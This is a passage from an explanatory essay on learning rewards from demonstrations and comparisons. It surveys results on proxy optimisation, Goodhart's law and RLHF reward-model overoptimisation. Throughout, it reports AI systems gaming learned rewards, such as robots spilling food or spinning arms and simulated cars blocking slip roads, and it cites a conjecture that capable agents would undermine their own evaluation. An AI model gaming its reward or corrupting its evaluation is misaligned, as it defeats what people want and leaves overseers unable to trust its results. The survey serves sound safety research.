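More demonstrations can reduce ε, but they don't change the second term. With a teaching risk of 0.6, a σ of 1, a mismatch of 0.05 and a spread of 3, the gap could be as large as 0.05 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.85. If new actions widened the spread to 30, the bound would rise to 18.05, even with the same demonstrator objective and learner features. The bound therefore rises when greater optimising power widens the spread. A system that can redesign a delivery network can reach outcomes much further apart than one that picks from three roads, so the same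 teaching risk is multiplied by a larger spread.

The theorem covers imitators, but a similar argument applies to an optimiser with correct weights on the visible features. Such an optimiser does at least as well as the demonstrator on the visible part of the reward, so any shortfall must come from the hidden part and is at most ρ times the spread. This bound is not guaranteed for an optimiser whose visible weights have absorbed part of a missing feature's weight, because it may do worse on the visible part as well.

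### Good behaviour that looks like a mistake

Haug and colleagues also show, in Proposition 1, that when the teaching risk is positive, a policy that is optimal under the true reward looks suboptimal under every reward function the learner could infer, except the one that is zero everywhere. Suppose the available policies can reach any point in a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If the true weights are (0.8, 0.6), the best point is (0.8, 0.6), with a value of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. A learner that sees only the first coordinate sees the demonstrator reach 0.8 when 1 was possible. If the learner assumes a positive weight, the demonstrator looks suboptimal. If it assumes a negative weight, the demonstrator looks much worse, because −1 was also possible.

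The demonstrator had given up some of the visible component in exchange for the hidden one. A system meant to improve on human behaviour would treat the missing 0.2 as a mistake and correct it by moving to (1, 0), where the true value is only 0.8.

Theorem 2 shows that, under the most favourable visible reward function, the demonstrator's apparent shortfall is at most the spread times ρ/√(1 − ρ²), multiplied by the largest factor by which A stretches any change. In the disc, this limit is 1.5, far above the actual shortfall of 0.2, but the limit falls to zero as the teaching risk does.

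Proposition 1 assumes that the set of reachable outcomes has a smooth boundary, as the disc does. In a decision process with finitely many states and actions, this set has corners, and a single corner can be the best point for many different weights. For example, if the fastest road is also the quietest, the dispatcher's choice will still be optimal in a learner's model that leaves out noise. The proposition describes what can happen when components compete, but it won't hold in every case.

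### A five-cell world and random worldviews

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row, whose rewards before scaling are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in any cell with equal probability and moves one cell left or right at each step. The learner's only feature records whether the agent is in the central cell. That cell has a weight of zero, so the feature captures none of the true weights and the teaching risk is 1.

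The best policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells. Its mirror image goes left and alternates between the two worst cells. Both policies visit the centre equally often, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's visible feature could learn either. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is worth about 6.2 and its mirror image about −6.2.

A demonstrator who knows that the learner lacks relevant features can limit how badly the learner might do by acting suboptimally. For example, the demonstrator could go to the centre and then alternate between the centre and the cell to its right. This policy is worth only about 2.1, but the worst policy the learner could confuse it with is worth −2.1. So an optimal demonstration may not be the best one for such a learner.

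To test learners in less contrived cases, Haug and colleagues used a grid of 400 squares divided into 100 blocks, with one feature and a random weight for each block. They gave the learners random worldviews of 1 to 100 dimensions, with five learners for each number of dimensions. Each learner matched an optimal demonstrator's feature expectations, as far as its worldview let it see them. As the teaching risk fell, performance varied less from learner to learner. But many learners did well even at fairly high risk, and Haug and colleagues call their bound overly conservative in general. High-risk learners did better when rewards in the distant future counted for more, because they then only needed to find some good block, even a remote one, and had time to reach it.

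These results suggest that an imitator can often do well despite a large blind spot. They are weaker evidence about the dispatcher's situation. When weights and worldviews are random, there is no particular reason for the hidden part of the reward to get worse as the visible part improves, whereas there may be a systematic link between a road's speed and its noise. The learners were also trying to match a good demonstrator rather than maximize their own reward functions.

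Calculating the teaching risk requires the true weights, so nobody can use it to check an unknown objective. In the paper, a teacher who knows those weights uses it to choose which feature to give the learner next. The teaching risk also misses some ways a component can go unmeasured. If the logs record noise but noise always rises and falls with tolls, the learner has a feature for each and the teaching risk is zero, even though the data cannot separate the two weights.

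### Abbeel and Ng's leftover term

When the features cannot fully express the true reward, Abbeel and Ng bound the learner's shortfall by a constant times ‖e‖∞, the largest absolute value of the leftover reward in any state. A short calculation gives the constant for the case where the learner's and expert's feature expectations match exactly. The two policies' values can then differ only in their discounted sums of leftover reward. Each sum lies within ‖e‖∞/(1 − γ) of zero, so the gap is at most 2‖e‖∞/(1 − γ). This limit is 20 times ‖e‖∞ when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and 200 times when it is 0.99.

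The phrase "in any state" includes states that the demonstrator never visited. With a weight of 0.4 per minute, the leftover is zero on the roads in the dispatcher's logs, so the features look complete by this measure, but it is −9 on the new road. A different weight on minutes could spread the error more evenly across the three roads, but the largest leftover would still be at least 4.5 in size. Like the bound from Haug and colleagues, this bound grows when the hidden component can take more extreme values among the available options, and a close fit to past behaviour does not show that the bound is small.

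### Imitating and optimising with the same weights

Both guarantees apply to a policy that matches the demonstrator's visible behaviour, not to one that maximises the learned reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains the difference by treating the reward function from each round of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator from every policy found so far. The reward's weights describe how the current policies still differ from the demonstrator, so the theorem gives no guarantee about a policy that maximises the final round's reward in a new city.

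A fleet that takes the 5-minute road on 88 per cent of nights will, like the van that copied the dispatcher's routes street by street, make no more noise than the dispatcher did, even if its reward gives a minute a weight of 0.4. Maximising that reward on the same roads would also do no harm, because the planner would take the faster road every night, which is the best choice under the dispatcher's true weights. Problems arise when the planner can use roads where the old relation between minutes and noise no longer holds.

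Experiments with simulated robots have shown that a learned reward function can fit the data well and still be wrong. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, learned reward functions from comparisons between pairs of recorded attempts, using a choice model much like the one in IRL. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. The learned reward function correctly predicted 97.6 per cent of the comparisons held back for testing. But nearly all the recorded attempts approached from the front, so the function rewarded moving the spoon ever further in that direction rather than bringing it close to the mouth. A robot trained on this function moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and sometimes beyond it. It succeeded in 60 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for a robot trained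 on the true reward, but its score under the learned reward function was more than twice as high as the other robot's.

In that test, the error arose because the reward function relied on a relation that held in the data but stopped holding once the robot began to optimise. The learner had all the information it needed, so a missing component was not the cause. Tien and colleagues report that hiding relevant features from the learner can make such errors worse.

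Imitation can also fail, depending on what the imitator copies. In the disc example, a learner that matches only the demonstrator's first coordinate of 0.8 might end up anywhere between (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The true value at (0.8, −0.6) is 0.28, well below the 0.8 that the optimiser achieved at (1, 0). The imitator has no incentive to move to that point, but its data doesn't rule it out. Copying the demonstrator's action in each situation would avoid this, except in cases like the sleeping residents, where the demonstrator was responding to something the learner cannot observe.

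An imitator can also fail when the environment changes. If developers build houses beside the motorway, the dispatcher may switch to another road, but a fleet that copies the old logs will not. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs after training. A robot trained only to imitate failed completely. Using a reward learned by a method that tries to separate the reward from the effects of the training environment, the robot developed a new crawling gait. The dispatcher's vans might likewise need a reward function to cope with new roads, but one learned from logs without noise could send them down the road that scores +4 but is worth −5.

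## What a strong optimiser does with an incomplete objective

AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* includes Russell's remark that an optimiser will often push the variables its objective omits to extreme values. The surrounding passage is about machines that make high-quality decisions, where quality means the expected utility of the outcome. As a machine gets better at deciding, it gets better at finding outcomes that score well, but the score does not restrain the variables it leaves out. Russell likened the result to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

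This happens often but not always, because an optimiser has no reason to change a variable unrelated to its objective. For example, a planner that counts only minutes and tolls gains nothing by repainting the vans. Whether a strong optimiser sacrifices something its objective omits depends on whether doing so frees anything it can use to meet that objective.

### Why omitted components fall to their floors

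*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which reducing any component of the world that people care about frees resources. The model describes the world by L numbers, one for each component. Higher numbers are better, so the dispatcher's dislike of noise would enter as a liking for quiet. True utility U rises with every component. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if a function C, which also rises with every component, is at most zero. Each component has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

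A human gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the components and rises with each of them. The robot then gradually changes the world, within the feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible. The model includes no other assumption about how the robot works.

If this process settles, every omitted component ends up at its floor (Theorem 1 in the paper). Suppose the robot had settled in a state where quiet was still above its floor. It could lower quiet slightly without changing the proxy, which ignores quiet. Because C rises with quiet, this would free some of the resource, which the robot could spend on saving a little more time. That would raise the proxy, so the robot had not reached the maximum.

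The argument holds for any positive weights on the proxy's components, so correcting the learned weights on minutes and tolls would not protect quiet. If a missing component has reversed the sign of a learned weight, so that the dispatcher seems to enjoy long trips, the theorem no longer applies as it stands. The optimiser would then favour longer trips, which is a different problem.

The result depends mainly on two of the model's assumptions. The first is strict increase. In the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer remarked that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work". In the reviewer's paraphrase, if moving in one direction always increases what is available in the others, an optimal agent will move as far as it can in that direction. This assumption does not hold in a city where the quickest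 roads cross empty fields, because waking people saves no time there, and the proof fails at its second step. The second assumption is that the robot can trade components in very small amounts, which a planner with three fixed routes cannot do.

The proof never mentions true utility. It establishes where the omitted components end up, but not whether people are worse off as a result.

### A recommender that helps before it harms

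Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of their four values. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of these values can add up to at most 100. The designer can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, and tells the system to maximise the sum of these two.

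Suppose that every floor is zero. The table compares the best state, the state that the proxy leads to and two possible starting points.

| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the designer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| First start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| Second start | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 2 |

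Full optimisation lowers true utility from 16 to 14.1 in the first starting state but raises it from 12 to 14.1 in the second, even though both runs end in the same state, with all diversity and well-being destroyed.

At the first starting point, the squares add up to only 80, so the system can raise revenue and engagement to 3.7 each before it has to reduce diversity or well-being. True utility is then 19.5. If the system goes on to reduce diversity and well-being equally, true utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four numbers are 5, then starts to fall. It is back to 16 when revenue and engagement are 7 and the other two are 1. Raising the proxy from 14 at that point to its maximum of 14.1 lowers true utility by almost 2 more units. A component near its floor uses very little of the resource, so the system has to give up a lot of it for a tiny gain elsewhere, and it does so because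 any gain in revenue or engagement raises the proxy.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that, with other proxies, true reward can also improve throughout optimisation, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover. A proxy that overstated the true reward of every outcome by the same amount would do no harm, because it would still rank the outcomes correctly. The damage depends on how the error varies among the outcomes that optimisation favours.

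### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For any utility level u, however low, the set of states that are worth at least u and satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Here, that means the set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction, so any trade between components, carried far enough, either becomes impossible or brings utility below u.

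If the condition holds for every u, then for any proxy that omits a component, a low enough floor on that component guarantees that optimisation will eventually push true utility below u. The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. By compactness, one of the states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the robot can lower the omitted component further, if its floor allows, and spend the freed resource on a component in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy must therefore end up in states worth less than u.

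Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the set is not compact for some u, there is a proxy that the robot could maximise while repeatedly returning to states worth at least u. They show that diminishing returns can be enough for compactness. The utility gained per unit of resource must never increase as a component grows, and must approach zero. The components' effects on utility and on resource use must also be additive, and the resources needed for another unit must never become negligible.

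The recommender does not fully illustrate the theorem, although the paper presents it as a case that meets the conditions. The sum of squares rises with a component only while that component is positive. A diversity of −7 would use as much of the resource as a diversity of +7, so pushing diversity below zero would free no more of the resource, and the harm stops at zero.

### Compactness is too weak and too strong

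Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), a philosophical analysis of the model, argues that compactness does not explain when proxies fail. His example has two components, happiness (x) and beauty (y), with floors at zero. True utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a component takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness gives x = 4.25 and y = 0.

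Compactness holds in this example, but whether the proxy does harm depends on the starting point. Optimisation lowers the total by 1.75 from (3, 3), which is worth 6, but raises it by 0.25 from (2, 2), which is worth 4. The floor on beauty prevents anything worse. If beauty could fall to −10, the optimiser would take it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would be about −5.7. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and compactness doesn't determine how low they are. Neth finds it too weak in this sense.

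The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Every state is at least as good as that limit, so the set in the condition contains everything the resource constraint allows, which stretches to infinity. Neth replaces x + y with the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all the states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, although the same optimiser still moves from (3, 3) to a worse state. The objection is sound because the harm depends only on how people rank the two states.

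### Two conditions based on balance

Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one omitted component is above its floor in every feasible state where true utility is highest. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy puts all the omitted components at their floors, so the result cannot be the best feasible state. Neth's example meets this condition because beauty is at 3.32 in the best state. But the result can still be better than the starting state, as it is when the example starts at (2, 2).

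Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some omitted component is above its floor at the start, and that every feasible state with that component at its floor is worse than the start. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than they were. The start at (3, 3) meets the condition because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but the start at (2, 2) does not meet it.

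Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. The recommender's first start is worth 16, and the designer could lose all diversity and still reach 17.3 by setting the other three components to 5.8 each. The same is true of well-being, so the condition fails. Optimising the proxy still causes a loss because it removes both diversity and well-being. The proof only requires the start to be better than every feasible state in which all the omitted components are at their floors together, and the best such state is worth 14.1, less than the start's 16.

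These conditions also require less of the utility function than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank against the starting state. Neither needs a scale for utility, which is convenient because choices alone do not determine the scale of a reward function.

Neth defends Actual Balance by suggesting that the world as it stands is at least somewhat well-rounded. This is more convincing when a competent demonstrator produced the starting state. The dispatcher chose the current routes with residents in mind, so a plan that woke everyone would have to save a great deal of time to be an improvement. Neth's suggestion is less convincing where the current state is bad, or where an optimiser can offer gains that the demonstrator never could.

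These results all describe where the process ends. Neth points out that they don't show how quickly it gets there. The recommender's true utility stayed above its initial value until the proxy had almost reached its maximum.

### Objectives that include everything and are still wrong

An objective can also include every component but combine them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study such errors with utilities bounded above and below. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it drives expected human value down to its lowest level in any state as optimising power grows without limit.

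A simple example is a railway junction where two trains approach and a system sets two switches. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning only one, depending on which, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The system gives the same values to the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1, so it will choose the crash.

Cross and colleagues prove that in a world with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect, one wrongly valued state is enough for a catastrophic proxy to exist. A world of twenty on-off switches, for example, has about a million states, so a check that allowed one error in a million could let such a proxy through. If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy generally needs one more error than there are perfect states.

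These theorems establish that a dangerous proxy could pass a given test, not that a learner is likely to arrive at one. The learner would have to overrate the worst state by enough to rank it above every other. But the theorems do show why a proxy's average accuracy is little reassurance when an optimiser will pick whichever option scores highest.

### What economists know about unmeasured work

Economists studied incomplete objectives in people long before AI researchers did. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

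In the main version of their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention given. Their first proposition concerns a builder renovating a house. The client can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some effort on these unmeasured qualities. The builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

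A bonus for speed makes the builder focus only on speed, and the job becomes worthless. Under a fixed wage, the builder has no preference about how to divide the time and will follow the client's wishes. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this kind of reasoning explains why bonuses are rarer in real contracts than simpler theories predict. In fast-food chains at the time, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentives. A manager with a strong incentive to sell might neglect the long-term value of a store that someone else owns.

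The fixed wage works because the builder is somewhat willing to do a good job anyway. A machine that acts only on its objective has no similar motive, so a constant reward would leave it indifferent between good work, bad work and none.

### Neglect without catastrophe

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt this theory to AI. Their agent divides a limited budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluation covers. Let w be a dimension's true weight, r its weight in the evaluation, and λ the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's own aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent acts as if the weights were:

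λr + (1 − λ)w for a covered dimension

(1 − λ)w for an uncovered one

Wang and Huang prove that, when effort has diminishing returns, an optimiser never puts more effort into dimensions its objective doesn't cover than it would under the true weights, and usually puts in less. Total value is below the best possible.

However, the loss can be small even when the agent puts much less effort into the uncovered dimension. Suppose there are two dimensions with true weights of 1, and the evaluation covers one of them with r = 1. If λ is 0.5, the agent acts on weights of 1 and 0.5. If quality is the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, so the uncovered dimension gets 20 per cent instead of 50 per cent. Total value is √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.34, about 5 per cent less than the 2√0.5 = 1.41 from an even split.

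An optimiser guided only by the evaluation would correspond to λ = 1, which the model excludes. It would put no effort into the uncovered dimension, and total value would fall by 29 per cent to 1, which is a serious loss but not a disaster.

For any λ below 1, a larger budget also improves the uncovered dimension. With four times as much effort available, the agent in the example would still devote 20 per cent of it to that dimension, whose quality would double. The recommender, by contrast, starts with plenty of diversity and well-being and uses them up. The agent in Wang and Huang's model contributes too little to something people want, whereas the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can take away what people already have, without limit if the floors are low enough.

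The third premise covers both kinds of behaviour, but only the second kind is a reason to expect catastrophe. Which kind to expect depends largely on how low the floors are, how well one component can substitute for another, how the components are related, and how far the optimiser can reach.

### Floors and substitutes

A component's floor is the worst level to which the optimiser can bring it. In Wang and Huang's model, effort cannot fall below zero, so neglect is the worst that can happen. Among the dispatcher's three original routes, a planner that ignores noise can do no worse than choose the back streets. Using them every night would do the residents real but limited harm. Components such as health or the safety of a water supply have much lower floors, and a system that could affect them would need more than correct weights on minutes and tolls.

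The loss from leaving one dimension at its floor also depends on whether more of another can make up for it. Adding square roots, as above, assumes that one dimension can partly replace the other. Suppose instead that value is the square root of the product of the two efforts, so that it is zero if either dimension gets no effort. An 80–20 split then gives 0.4 where an even split gives 0.5, a loss of 20 per cent instead of 5. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder is a case of this kind, since no amount of punctuality makes up for careless work.

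The same behaviour can therefore be a minor inefficiency or a total failure, and an incomplete record of choices may not show which. Every route in the dispatcher's logs left most of the city asleep, so the logs might suggest that minutes trade against quiet at a constant rate. Residents who would accept one bad night a month might not accept thirty, and a learner that assumes a weighted sum cannot represent this.

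### How the components are related

An optimiser may protect an omitted component by accident if that component improves along with the measured ones. Wang and Huang note that effort on reasoning might improve both the accuracy and the coherence of an answer, so evaluating one would also help the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that rewarding teachers for test scores becomes more attractive if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

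The relation between a measure and its target has to hold among the options that the optimiser will choose, which may differ from those in the data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation in past data doesn't establish that maximising the measure will maximise the target, but that this doesn't mean every proxy becomes harmful or more optimisation always makes things worse.

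Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Some researchers have worked out how this affects the options with the highest scores. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error. If the true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the amount by which an option's score exceeds the mean comes from its true value. The option with the highest score out of a million is therefore still likely to be a good one.

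If errors are occasionally enormous, however, the options with the highest scores are mostly those with the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how common very large errors are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the usual assumption that errors are unrelated to true values, and finds that optimisation can then do harm where it would otherwise be useless. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the expected true value falls without limit in the worst cases.

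The error in the dispatcher's score for a road came from noise above the usual level. That error can be very large only if some available road is very loud, so its possible size again depends on floors. The error is also probably related to true value, because extra noise makes the score too high and the road worse.

### How far the optimiser can reach

Giving an optimiser new powers can leave people better or worse off, depending on whether those powers add more to the measured components than they allow the optimiser to take from the others. In Neth's example, suppose a new technology raises the resource limit from 20 to 2,000. Maximising happiness alone now gives x = 10.97 and y = 0, so people who started at (3, 3) gain almost 5 instead of losing 1.75. They are better off than when they started, though further than before from the best possible total, which is now 19.9. If the technology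 also lets beauty fall to −10, their total drops to about 1 and they lose again.

New powers also tend to create new things to measure. Wang and Huang assume that each tool an agent can use adds a dimension of quality, as does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring 55 dimensions and 100 tools bring 5,050. A designer who could check five dimensions per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100. The count doesn't measure how much each dimension matters, and many pairs may hardly matter. Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a full proof, that a capable enough agent would start putting effort into making its own evaluation less accurate.

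*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most pessimistic result about reach. It considers an agent that pursues a fixed objective defined over outcomes. It assumes that true reward always lies between −1 and 1, so the result doesn't depend on utilities without a lower limit. An outcome is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best an agent could do with no information about the world or about what people want. The lower baseline is the result of skilfully maximising an objective unrelated to what people want.

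They illustrate the gap with a humanoid robot. An untrained robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, which would probably be terrible for people. Under the conditions they assume, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. This applies to objectives learned from human choices as well as those written by hand.

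The conclusion assumes that nearly all the outcomes a capable agent could bring about are much worse than the present. This resembles Actual Balance, but on a far larger scale. The assumption is plausible for a system that could remake most of what people depend on, but much less plausible for one that only chooses roads. Marklund and colleagues also prove that the same imperfect objective can be valuable when the agent is less capable. If designers limit the agent's capabilities to the right degree, it avoids catastrophe and achieves more than an agent with no information would, much as the recommender did the most good when it stopped well short of its maximum.

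## Evidence from systems trained on learned or partial objectives

To learn what people want, chatbot developers usually show them pairs of answers and ask which is better, rather than watching how they act. The developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and much of the evidence on optimising learned objectives comes from it.

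### How reward models resemble IRL

RLHF and IRL both infer a reward from choices. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, treat them as special cases of one framework, in which a learner interprets human choices through a model of how people choose. The usual model in RLHF is the exponential one, applied to two options:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

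As with the dispatcher's toll roads, a preference of 73 per cent implies a difference in reward of about 1.

Comparisons have some advantages over logs. The designer decides what people compare, so the comparisons can include options that nobody would choose in practice, such as the short cut through the hospital grounds. Later consequences also cause less trouble. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) models each answer as a single decision, so potential shaping can only add a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect which answer is best.

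But people can judge only what the designer shows them. A dispatcher comparing two routes on a screen that lists only minutes and tolls cannot take noise into account, even if they would consider it on the job.

A system trained on a learned reward can go wrong because the data left out something that mattered, or because the learner used a wrong model of how people choose. Even when the data contain the necessary information, the learner can estimate the reward incorrectly from a limited number of examples. Only the first problem, missing data, bears directly on the claim that IRL cannot weight what the data do not measure. Much of the best-known evidence concerns estimation error, so it supports that claim less than it may seem to.

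### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a system optimises a learned reward harder. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

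The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original one. The gold score R then followed these curves, where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form from results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline came later.

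Estimation error was the main cause of the decline. The proxies received the same prompts and answers as the gold model, so they were not missing any inputs. Gao and colleagues compare the decline to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy ignores relevant features. The outcomes are similar, but more comparisons improved these proxies, whereas a learner would never learn about noise from more logs. As the paper acknowledges, the set-up also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want. A missing component of the objective could well lie in that gap.

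Later studies have broadly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The peak true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If it were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase would raise the peak by only about 40 per cent. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

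Collecting new ratings as the system changes also helps, though the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes diminishing gains from each round. Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always reduce performance on the true objective.

### Why a good fit is not enough

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the question of what a close fit to the comparisons guarantees once a system starts optimising the learned reward. An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) suggests that it may guarantee very little. A language model can give three answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the better two 49 per cent of the time and the worst 2 per cent. The learned reward puts a weight of 0.6 on quality and 0.4 on an irrelevant trait, for which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Their rewards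 are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward.

The learned reward correctly ranks 92 per cent of pairs of different answers drawn from this model, because the worst answer rarely appears. Choosing the answer with the highest learned reward from a batch of 4 raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84. But choosing from a batch of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because 87 per cent of such batches contain the worst answer. So as optimisation increases, a reward that looks accurate on ordinary answers can produce the same rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed.

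Tien and colleagues found similar errors in two simulated robot tasks besides the spoon task. They trained each reward function on 52,326 comparisons and gave it all the information it needed. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The learned reward predicted 96.6 per cent of the test comparisons correctly, but the robot trained on it spun its arm very fast and succeeded in 10 per cent of trials, compared with 83 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. In the other task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. Test accuracy was 92.8 per cent, but the robot succeeded in 1 per cent of trials when trained on the learned reward and 97 per cent when trained on the true reward.

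These failures were estimation errors too. The spinning arm exploited a slight correlation between speed and reward in the training data. In the language-model experiments of *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model similarly learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

Tien and colleagues also made the simulated raters inconsistent in the way the exponential choice model assumes. Test accuracy was at least as good as with perfectly consistent raters, but the trained robots did far worse. In theory, such inconsistency helps a learner, as it did with the toll roads. That benefit depends on having enough data and a reward function of the right form, and a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers is much more complex than the toll-road model, which had only two weights, on minutes and tolls.

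### Hiding a component on purpose

One of Tien and colleagues' experiments is closer to the dispatcher's case. They again used the robot that feeds a person with a spoon, but hid the food from the reward model, even though the comparisons still depended on whether the person got the food. The table shows how the trained robots performed.

| What the robot optimised | True reward | Success rate (%) |
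|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, all relevant features visible | 126.1 | 97.3 |
| Learned reward, food hidden | −120.8 | 4.0 |
| True reward, food hidden from the robot | 128.9 | 99.0 |

The last row shows that a robot that couldn't see the food could still feed the person if it received the true reward, so blindness alone did not make the task impossible. The fault lay in the learned reward, which led the robot that optimised it to bring the spoon close to the person's mouth but spill the food on the way.

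This is good evidence that leaving out a component can do serious harm. The reward model's errors resembled omitted-variable bias. It gave more weight to the spoon's position, and also to a joint angle and two robot movements that had nothing to do with the true reward. But the result comes from one simulated task, and results in that task vary with the set-up. In the earlier spoon test, also with nothing hidden, the success rate was only 60 per cent, though that is still far above 4 per cent.

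Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, provide evidence about optimising partial objectives in more complicated settings. They call a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that an ordinary "base" policy encounters, which excludes objectives that were never sensible. They call the proxy hacked if optimising it leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs in each setting.

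| Setting | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Motorway traffic (thousands) | Counts average speed instead of journey times | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
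| Watering tomatoes | Adds a bonus for standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | Uses a small reward model in place of a large one | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |

Optimising the proxy made things worse in every setting. In the traffic simulation, the self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads, so motorway traffic moved freely while drivers waiting to join barely moved. Average speed had been a reasonable measure of human driving because people rarely block slip roads.

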